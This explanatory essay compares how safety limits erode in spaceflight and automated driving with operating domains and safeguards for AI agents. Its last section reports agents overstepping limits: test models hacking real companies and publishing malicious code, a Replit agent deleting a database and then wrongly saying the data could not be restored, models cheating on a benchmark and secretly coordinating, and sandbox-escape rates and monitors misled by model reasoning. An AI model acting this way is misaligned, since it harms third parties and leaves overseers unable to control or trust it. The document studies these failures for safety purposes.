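Looking away usually has no consequences, and people take that as evidence that it is safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can make this mistake. Her *System Effects* compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings in Challenger's booster joints for years, and foam had been striking the shuttles for years before it destroyed Columbia. NASA's engineers knew about both problems and gradually came to accept them, which Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

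When O-ring damage on one shuttle flight was followed by little or none on the next, the engineers believed they had fixed the problem. They attributed unusually bad damage to freak circumstances and came to see frequent damage as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they used a heat-resistant putty as an extra seal for the O-rings, and that NASA came to see the risk as acceptable because the shuttle kept returning. Senior reviewers relied on the project teams' own analysis, so each decision to accept the risk became the basis for the next.

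A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The space shuttle flew 24 missions without a disaster before the Challenger accident. If every launch had carried a 1-in-35 chance of disaster, NASA would have had about an even chance of completing those 24 missions safely.

Of these crashes, Uber's is the closest parallel to what happened at NASA, because Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, and the company had not designed the software to account for them. It is unclear whether anyone at Uber formally considered and accepted the risk, as NASA's engineers did.

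A rule can lapse without anyone formally accepting the risk. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators found no culprit in almost two years, and everyone involved had behaved much as an organisational theorist would expect. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from what the written procedure requires.

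Practical drift fits drivers better than Vaughan's theory does, because drivers don't hold a review before deciding that looking away for a few seconds is acceptable. The rule to watch the road stays in the manual, while the habit of looking away forms separately. But both theories come from detailed studies of disasters, which makes them better at explaining an accident afterwards than at predicting which breaches will lead to one. Many organisations presumably drift for years without a disaster, and so are never studied in this way.

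### Protections that seem unnecessary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explains why companies give up protections even when nobody intends to take more risk. He pictures work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff save effort to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, and people may not know where that boundary is until they cross it.

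Backup protections can make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a car's software misses a hazard once in 1,000 trips, the operator fails to catch one in ten of those misses, and separate emergency braking fails in one in ten of the remaining cases. If the failures are independent, the car crashes once in 100,000 trips. Without the emergency braking, it crashes once in 10,000 trips, or ten times as often. But a company that removes the braking and then runs 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and may conclude that it never needed the braking.

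Rasmussen argued that for this reason defences tend to decay under cost pressure, and that each person's safety comes to depend on whether others have kept their own defences in place. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, separate decisions about its loading, passenger numbers, timetable and docking had all reduced the safety margin, and none of the people who made them could see their combined effect. According to Vaughan, NASA cut its safety staff while increasing the number of flights. Uber stopped using both a second operator and Volvo's emergency braking.

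A later paper, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. It shows that the pressures Rasmussen described are enough to cause drift, but not that they did so in any particular company. Uber also had a technical reason for disabling the braking, the radar conflict, so cost pressure does not fully explain that decision.

### Names, advertisements and updates

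Drivers also learn what a system is for from its name and its advertising. IIHS researchers surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. Among them, 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla's Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). All three groups also said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, 2024).

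The names alone don't explain the figures. "Assist" is more informative than "Autopilot", but Super Cruise had the highest figure, although its name suggests less automation than "Autopilot" and General Motors restricts it to mapped roads. Its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the system lets people take their hands off the wheel. The owners also differed in age and sex. The survey results therefore don't separate the effect of marketing from the effects of the design or the kind of person who buys the car. The questions were also about the driver's role, so the answers don't show whether owners knew which roads the manual excluded.

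Tesla's recent advertising still contradicts its instructions to drivers. In social media posts quoted by Electrek, the company has called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) "your personal chauffeur", which implies that the driver doesn't need to watch the road. California's case made Tesla change two names, but drivers also get that idea from advertising like this.

There is less evidence that software updates widen domains faster than companies test them. Waymo's September 2025 update made its cars worse at waiting for school buses, which suggests that its tests missed something, but the update did not change the declared domain. Researchers have barely studied how updates affect drivers. Mueller and colleagues list 12 versions of Tesla's software that ran in their cars during the study, but did not examine what difference the versions made. In the Volvo research, the team also changed how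 it recruited people between software versions, so it could not attribute differences in the groups' behaviour to the software.

A software update can weaken the driver's supervision even if it improves the driving. Nkusi and colleagues expect that as systems reach obvious limits less often, drivers will get fewer reminders of their role, and the rare failures that remain will become more dangerous. Regulators would miss this effect if they tested only whether the new software drives better.

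### Limits that have held

Limits do not always erode. A driver can learn the timing of an alert but cannot loosen a geofence through habit, because the software checks the car's position the same way on every trip. Only the maker can loosen it. NASA also kept some limits despite heavy pressure to launch. According to Vaughan, it always stopped flying to repair a clear threat to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, and tolerated only ambiguous problems.

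Rules on monitoring drivers have become stricter. Europe's older approvals typically relied on detecting hands on the wheel, but UN Regulation 171 requires new systems to track where the driver is looking. Some systems already respond quickly. In tests for IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Lexus's Teammate sounded an alert four seconds after the driver looked away and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven other systems took more than 15 seconds to give a warning that the driver could see as well as hear or feel.

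Some drivers accept such limits. In the 2022 survey, most owners who had received attention reminders found them helpful, and after learning the purpose of lockouts, most respondents said lockouts would make them feel safer. According to *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, 87% of 3,475 owners said they usually or always drove with the monitoring on.

Design may help as well. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that users of these systems were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are survey answers, though, and the Tesla recordings suggest that people may behave less carefully than they say.

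A wider domain can also be a safe one. In July 2026, after Waymo had expanded to many more streets, IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than human drivers'. This average could hide a dangerous condition, and IIHS also called for better tracking of safety as the service grows, but the result is strong evidence that expansion does not always lead towards disaster.

### How to tell expansion from erosion

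Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible, and let people learn to cope near it. He doubted that very wide margins would last, because people under pressure use them up in unpredictable ways. On this view, a domain that is far too cautious may erode sooner than a realistic one, so a maker with good evidence that its domain is too cautious has a safety reason to widen it.

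The order of events helps to distinguish a justified expansion of a limit from erosion. In a justified expansion, the maker defines the new condition, sets a standard for it, tests the system against that standard and then allows use in that condition. When a limit erodes, people use the system in the new condition first and then cite the lack of accidents as justification. It also matters whether the protections suit the new condition, and whether someone who gains nothing from the change can refuse or reverse it.

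A system has to be tested in the added condition itself, because success elsewhere is weak evidence that it can handle that condition. If it fails in a fraction *f* of encounters with the condition, its chance of handling *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, it would have a 5% chance of handling 3,000 encounters without a failure. A maker therefore needs about 3,000 representative encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Millions of ordinary miles cannot replace these encounters, but a realistic enough simulator or test track can supply some of them.

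| Change | Defined beforehand? | Evidence about the new conditions | Could an outsider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 raises the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h | Yes | Tests before each approval | Yes, the approval authority |
| Cruise sells driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco | Yes | Largely the company's own | Yes, California's permit agencies |
| Uber puts one operator in each car | Yes, by Uber | A tablet made recording easier, but Uber rarely checked attention | No |
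| Autopilot drivers take their hands off for longer | No | Uneventful trips | No, though the car can lock them out |

By this test, the change to Regulation 157 is a justified expansion, and the drivers' habit is erosion. Uber's change was also erosion, even though it was deliberate, because the company reduced supervision to one person without good evidence that this person would keep watching. Cruise's expansion meets most of the conditions, but its car still dragged a pedestrian. More evidence about daytime driving would not have shown what the software would do with someone trapped under the car.

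## What would an operating domain for an AI agent contain?

An operating domain for an AI agent would state which tasks the agent may do, which data and tools it may use, whom it may deal with, how much money it may move and how long it may run. It would also state whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who supervises it. Since 2023, researchers have published several proposals for applying the vehicle ODD to AI systems. They have tested some parts, such as hard-coded rules and refusals of off-topic requests, but none of the proposals includes evidence that a complete domain keeps an agent within its limits.

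### A taxonomy for AI in general

An early proposal is Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper that the security company Trail of Bits published in March 2023. A copy was posted to arXiv in June 2026. Khlaaf objected that most auditors examine the general properties of AI systems without considering where people will use them. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "generic" vehicles for every purpose, and Khlaaf wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model.

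| Category | What it lists | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 fields of use | Health, law, finance, transport |
| Users and agents | People who use, own or train the system or appear in its data, and nine roles for a "human in the loop" | End user, data labeller |
| Vector | Places where a hazard can enter or spread | Training data, sensors, source code, interfaces |
| Protected characteristics | 19 traits linked to unfair treatment | Age, disability, race |
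| Assets | Things an organisation could lose | Data, money, computing power |

An assessor chooses the field of use, works through combinations of the other categories, and rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. One of Khlaaf's three sample entries combines health, end users, training data and race. It describes a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data under-represented them.

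This is a good way to look for hazards before deployment, but it gives software little to check afterwards. "Health" is too broad to work as a boundary. Race is listed to make sure the system works equally well for everyone inside the domain, so it is not an operating condition like rain. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to others and reports no test of the method.

The taxonomy also has no category for the actions a system may take. This gap matters more for agents than for a model that only produces text. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) addresses actions more directly, and its recommendations include constraining what an agent can do, requiring approval and keeping the agent interruptible.

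### A profile for agents in finance

The most detailed proposal for agents is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026). Several contributors work at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu and colleagues argue that a single description of operating conditions is not enough for agents, because they can do many more kinds of task than automated vehicles. Their profile therefore has four parts: how autonomously the agent works, its ODD, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

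In this scheme, the ODD covers the use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases.

| Business area | Use cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and consumer banking | 8 | Resolving disputes |
| Lending and credit | 7 | Processing mortgage applications |
| Payments | 4 | Repairing failed transfers |
| Financial crime and compliance | 10 | Sorting alerts about suspicious transactions |
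| Markets | 6 | Handling margin calls |
| Wealth and asset management | 5 | Rebalancing portfolios |
| Insurance and treasury | 5 | Sorting insurance claims |
| Internal functions | 7 | Software development |

Hsu and colleagues also require "boundary detection", which means an agent must recognise when a request, observation, resource or situation lies outside its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or pass the matter to someone else. For example, a market research agent should refuse an instruction to act on a margin call.

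That example is easy because the two jobs look different, but the draft's own worked example is harder. An agent sorts alerts about possible money laundering in retail accounts, but only those for structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid attention) and the rapid movement of funds. Terrorist financing and sanctions evasion are outside its domain. But an alert for rapid movement may turn out to involve terrorist financing, and the agent can tell that it has left its domain only if it can recognise terrorist financing, which it was not assessed on. Waymo's cars had the same difficulty with closed freeway lanes.

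Two other features of the profile address weaknesses in the vehicle rules. SAE's driving levels depend on what the maker intends, whereas Hsu and colleagues would use approval logs to set an agent's tier. If staff approve everything reflexively, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, whatever its settings. The profile also expires after a fixed period (one month in the money-laundering example), or sooner if the model, tools, scope or controls change materially. A software update like the one that made Waymo's cars worse around school buses would therefore trigger a new assessment.

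All of this is still a framework. The draft's plan is to check first whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, and to test real deployments later.

### What researchers have tested

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the ODD and the minimal risk condition to agents built on language models. It keeps the physical surroundings, sensors and context from vehicle domains, and adds two dimensions for who has authorised the activity and which social or privacy rules apply. Within the domain, a second set of limits specifies the agent's autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it may run before a checkpoint. It is a position paper that uses a care robot as an illustration and reports no experiment.

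*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines a similar "operational envelope". Its pilot tested ways of writing test cases, not whether agents stay inside the envelope. The proposal requires the tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations. The preferred method covered 48.3% on average, against 33.1% for a common alternative, although each set had only 30 test cases and a larger set might have covered more.

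Coverage alone would not be enough, because a pass rate also depends on the mix of test cases, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. Tuan and Sanyal generate at least two cases for every regulation, no matter how often it comes up, so an agent that passes 95% of their tests would not necessarily handle 95% of customers correctly.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models can recognise the edge of a domain. It gave 20 open-weight models written instructions for 21 narrow jobs, then asked them unrelated exam questions. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the questions when they were asked plainly and 71% when they were disguised as part of the job. One version of Mistral refused 76% of the disguised questions in English, but it also refused 27% of legitimate requests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.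 The study measured answers to harmless questions, not actions.

Rules enforced in code have worked better than rules given only as instructions. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. When the rules appeared only in the agent's instructions, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Checks built into the tools blocked all of these violations.

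The checks did not make the agents less useful. With GPT-5, the in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with the checks and 59% without them, possibly because it could use the error message after a blocked action to correct its mistake. But the researchers counted only violations that software could detect, which excluded the 26% of rules that concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common-sense judgements such as whether a customer has really asked for compensation.

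### From roads to tasks

Most attributes of a driving domain have a rough equivalent for an agent.

| Driving | Agent | Typical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Tasks | Which jobs it may take on |
| Mapped area | Data, tools and permissions | Which records it may read and which systems it may change |
| Other road users | Counterparties | Which customers, suppliers or other agents it may deal with |
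| Speed | Amounts of money | A cap on each payment and on the total |
| Time of day and length of trip | Duration | Working hours, or a maximum number of steps |
| Distance needed to stop | Reversibility | Which actions someone can still undo, and for how long |
| Driver or remote operator | Human supervision | Who approves actions and who takes over |

A spending limit has to apply to the total as well as to each payment, because an agent can split one forbidden payment into several permitted ones. Speed limits do not have this problem, since a car cannot get around a 40 mph limit by making two trips at 30 mph.

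Reversibility has no close counterpart in vehicle ODDs, but it affects how much autonomy is acceptable for an agent. Hsu and colleagues rank actions in twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, and they class moving funds as irreversible. People can discard an unsent draft, but they can seldom take back a message sent to a customer. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that reads records unsupervised is less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click.

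### A domain for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Hong and colleagues give "refunds above $50 require approval" as an example of a business rule. The other figures here are invented.

| Attribute | Condition | Software can check | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Refunds for damaged, faulty or missing items; no injury claims | The reason the customer selects | Whether the reason is true; whether a message describes an injury |
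| Data | The customer's own orders, deliveries and messages | Access rights | Whether the records are accurate |
| Tools | Look up orders, issue refunds, send messages, pass cases to staff | Everything | Nothing |
| Permissions | Pay only the original card, and never more than the price | Everything | Nothing |
| Counterparty | The account holder who placed the order | The login | Whether someone else is using the account |
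| Money | $50 per order, $100 per customer in 30 days, $5,000 a day in total | Everything | Nothing |
| Duration | Within 30 days of the delivery date; 20 steps per case | Everything | Nothing |
| Reversibility | The shop holds each refund for an hour before paying | The delay | Which refunds to cancel |
| Supervision | Staff handle anything over a limit and review one refund in 20 | Whether a case reached them | Whether they looked at it properly |

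The shop could turn some of the judgements into checks, for example by letting the agent pay only if the customer has selected "faulty" from a menu. Software can enforce that rule, but it would check what the customer clicked, not whether the lamp works. Tesla's check for hands on the wheel had a similar weakness.

A customer reports that a $120 lamp delivered 12 days ago does not work. The price is over the $50 limit, so staff should handle the case, and a refund by the agent would be outside its domain. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent may still pay the refund, perhaps in three instalments of $40. A check on each payment would allow all three, but a check on the order's total would stop the second, and staff would have an hour to cancel the first.

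**A $38 vase.** Another customer sends a photograph of a broken vase. The request meets every condition that software can check, but the customer has edited the photograph, and the shop did not build the agent to detect edited pictures. The domain therefore includes requests that the agent is not competent to handle. The money limits reduce the damage, but someone with enough accounts could still make 131 such claims a day before reaching the $5,000 cap. The shop has to improve the agent or send claims that rely on photographs to staff.

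Tuan and Sanyal describe a real case of this kind at a Vietnamese bank. An agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list missed two matches because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank was running the agent in shadow mode, a trial alongside its normal process. Checking Vietnamese names was plainly part of the agent's job, so a stricter boundary would not have helped.

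**A $45 parcel.** A third customer's parcel never arrived, and the refund is within every limit. The agent sends the payment instruction after the one-hour delay, but the connection fails before the payment company replies, so the agent has no confirmation that the customer was paid. The order record still shows no refund, so the $50 check would allow a second payment. This is an unplanned state inside the domain if the shop never decided what the agent should do when a payment may have gone through.

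### Stopping halfway through a task

Ending the program would not resolve the third case. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the agent's effects on the world, which may be impossible to undo. The effects that remain depend on when the program is stopped.

| The refund agent stops after | What it leaves behind | What has to happen next |
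|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | No changes | Staff can start again |
| Sending the payment, with no reply | A customer who may or may not have the money | Someone checks with the payment company |
| Confirming the payment, but before updating the order | A record that invites a second refund | Someone corrects the record |
| Updating the order, but before telling the customer | A customer who may complain or claim again | Someone sends the message |

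*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that retrying after a failed connection is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through, or some way to ensure that a repeat has no further effect. The shop could give each refund a unique number, so that the payment company treats a second instruction with the same number as a copy. The agent could then safely resend the $45 payment.

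Otherwise, the shop may have to undo what the agent did. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) sets the goal that a failed run should leave no side effects. *Planarian* (2026) is a system that saves copies of an agent's local files and records a compensating action for each change it makes elsewhere, such as cancelling an order it has placed. Researchers have tested it in experiments, but it depends on those compensating actions being available and working. The shop can ask for its $45 back, but the customer may refuse, and the shop can't undo a message promising a refund once the customer has read it.

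Stopping can also harm people who were relying on the agent to finish. For example, a customer may have returned the goods and still be waiting for a refund. An agent that screens card payments for fraud has no neutral state to stop in, because blocking every payment leaves people unable to buy food or fuel, and allowing every payment lets the fraud through.

Many agents may also stop at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. If the shop receives 20 refund requests an hour and its staff can handle four, an hour-long failure at the payment company would leave them with five hours of work. Under that pressure, the staff may start approving requests without reading them.

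Besides a full stop, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes pausing an agent, narrowing what it may do, deferring an action and referring it to a person. It treats rollback as the option that requires the most from the software. In the care-robot example from Bensalem and colleagues, one of three rooms is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit and lets the robot make the other two. The refund agent could likewise stop making payments but keep answering questions about deliveries.

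For agents that act without real-time approval, Hsu and colleagues require a "defined and tested safe state, to the extent possible". The evidence should cover how the system halts dangerous actions, limits damage, preserves data, reverses changes and recovers. For the refund agent, a safe state would probably mean that every payment is explained, the record shows every completed step, and a named staff member has accepted the case. The agent also has to establish what has already happened before it acts to reach that state. Cruise's software failed to do this before it pulled over.

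## Have AI agents already gone beyond their stated limits?

AI agents have already gone beyond their stated limits. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In most of these tests, a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Agents have also exceeded their limits in ordinary work, deleting a customer's database in one case and posting bad advice in another. Some of these agents carried on even though they had enough information to tell that they had left their domain, whereas Uber's car never recognised that a pedestrian was crossing in front of it.

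### Four tests with an open door

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in its own testing. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which belonged to an outside company, Irregular, left internet access open.

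| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How it described the outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It got onto the internet early on | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the hidden information | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
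| Unreleased research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system nearby | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Entered a third party's machine and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise |

Tesla had written down a limit for Autopilot but had not built in a way to enforce it. Anthropic, by contrast, relied on the test environment to confine the models, and its instructions never listed which systems they were allowed to attack. The statement "You have no internet access" described the environment without forbidding anything, so once the barrier failed, the models had no written rule about where to stop.

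Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because they would have blocked the exercise too. Without them it needed some other protection, as Uber did when it turned off Volvo's emergency braking. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on a released model would have stopped all three incidents it studied closely.

### What the models could have noticed

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information Mythos 5 had received, without the surrounding context, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such evidence at only about 1% of its steps.

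Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with small changes. When stronger signs that the situation was real were added just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

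Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. That earlier view has some merit, since the models' developer had told them they were in a simulation and much of their training takes place in simulations. But an honest mistake should become less likely as the evidence against it grows, and in the replays, stronger evidence barely changed what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state weakly support its current explanation, though the company considers them inconclusive.

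Opus 4.7 made a different error. In follow-up questions, it usually identified the company as real, but in 75% of its answers it also described the attack as permitted. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of replays, but this fell to 23% when a notice on the system forbade access, and to zero when the operator gave a direct instruction. A written list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented this incident even if the model still had internet access.

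However, written limits can lose their effect quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps after the reminder. Drivers, by comparison, take weeks to get used to ignoring a warning.

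The other two models had no good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when it lost its target, but another configuration error kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. For the research model, Anthropic replayed the moment when the target disappeared, with a command added to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used it within four steps in every replay. Such a command is roughly equivalent to a minimal risk condition, and the lack of a working one seems to have made both incidents more likely.

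People reviewing the runs could also have missed the problem. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. When it read only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

### Meta, Google, OpenAI and a British test

Meta's case looks much like Anthropic's. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access during an evaluation, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Meta promised a full account later (Fortune, 2026), but its first statement was too brief and vague to show what information the model had. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo,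 2026) makes the same complaint.

Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test run by Irregular. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the breaches mainly to human error in setting up the test and reports that Gemini apparently retrieved no information.

A news report quoted by Willison (2026) links Irregular to similar incidents at all four developers, so one contractor's mistakes may account for much of the pattern. These disclosures are therefore not independent evidence of how often containment fails, but they do suggest that models from several companies will attack real systems when a test lets them reach those systems.

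In OpenAI's best-known case, an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two of OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Fortune reports that OpenAI later found the models had been using an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

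In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The model used fake identities to submit malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic considered this behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Better isolation would not have been a remedy, because the testers wanted the model online and needed limits on what it did there.

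### Ordinary work

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write software from a description. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, then wrongly told him he could not restore the data.

Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze in plain words, so it did not need to detect anything subtle. But the NTSB would call the freeze a soft constraint, because the agent could still delete the database. Replit later added a hard constraint by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

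Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar incident inside the company. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Limiting the model's permissions to that researcher's jobs would have contained the mistake.

Access controls would have helped less in a case at Meta. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted a public reply on its own initiative, and its advice was wrong. *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that this gave employees unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

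If the agent had needed approval to post, the engineer might have caught the error. But the engineer could have read the bad advice and passed it on anyway. Limits on an agent's tools do not cover what people do with its answers, and those people may have permissions that the agent lacks.

### How these cases compare with the cars

Most of the incidents resemble use outside the domain, but several involve more than one kind of failure.

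| Case | Stated limit | Meant to enforce it | What the agent could have noticed | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 | No internet access | Test environment | Signs of real systems; lack of permission | Use outside the domain |
| Research model and early Opus 4.6 | No internet access | Test environment | That the original target had gone | Unplanned state inside the domain, then use outside it |
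| Muse Spark and Gemini | A closed test | Test environment | Too little published to tell | Use outside the domain |
| OpenAI's models | A closed test | Test environment | That they were getting around a barrier | Use outside the domain |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | Online, but without permission for these actions | Mostly the model itself | That real people were involved | Inside the domain by place, outside it by action |
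| Replit's agent | No changes without permission | The agent itself | The explicit instruction | Use outside the domain |
| Mythos Preview | End one job | The agent itself | The warnings | Use outside the domain |
| Meta's workplace agent | Analyse a question | The agent and the engineer | That nobody had asked for a public reply | Use outside the domain; for the advice, a domain wider than competence |

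This pattern makes locks look more useful for agents than they would have been in Tempe or San Francisco, because a working barrier would have prevented the break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google. But companies looked for incidents in a way that favours this result. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it started by looking for signs of internet access. That method suits finding agents that have left a closed test, but it is likely to miss an agent that has done its permitted job badly, such as a refund agent that accepts a doctored photograph.

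The OpenAI case has no real equivalent among the cars. A driver may try to get around a limit, but the driving software does not look for a way through its geofence to reach a destination on the other side. An agent may do so if it cannot finish its task within the limits. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model began attacking outside systems after it had failed to complete the exercise or lost its target. A boundary for agents therefore has to withstand attempts to get past it, as well as mistakes about where it is.

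### What the published rates measure

Anthropic has tested how often its models cross a boundary when a simulated task gives them a reason to. In one set of exercises, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the models worked on ordinary software tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment that separates a program from other systems.

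| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but took severely harmful actions more often than Sonnet 5. How often a model stays within bounds therefore depends on the boundary and on what the model gains by crossing it.

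Later models have continued to improve on some of these measures. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This test does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 oversteps in ordinary tasks.

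Testers choose situations that tempt a model to overstep, and in Anthropic's exercises an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. To estimate from test results how often a model would overstep in real use, a developer would also need to know how often users create such situations. Suppose one task in 10,000 has no permitted solution and an agent takes a harmful action in a third of those. It would do so in about one task in 30,000, or roughly 33 times a day in a service that handles a million tasks daily. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its exercises arise in real use.

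A model may also behave better or worse because it suspects a test. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better in a setting they took to be real. But a model might also behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

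In the British test, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better, but that Anthropic and the Institute disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it.

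Even a rate of zero may not hold outside the test that produced it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0% in Anthropic's sandbox exercises, but an outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

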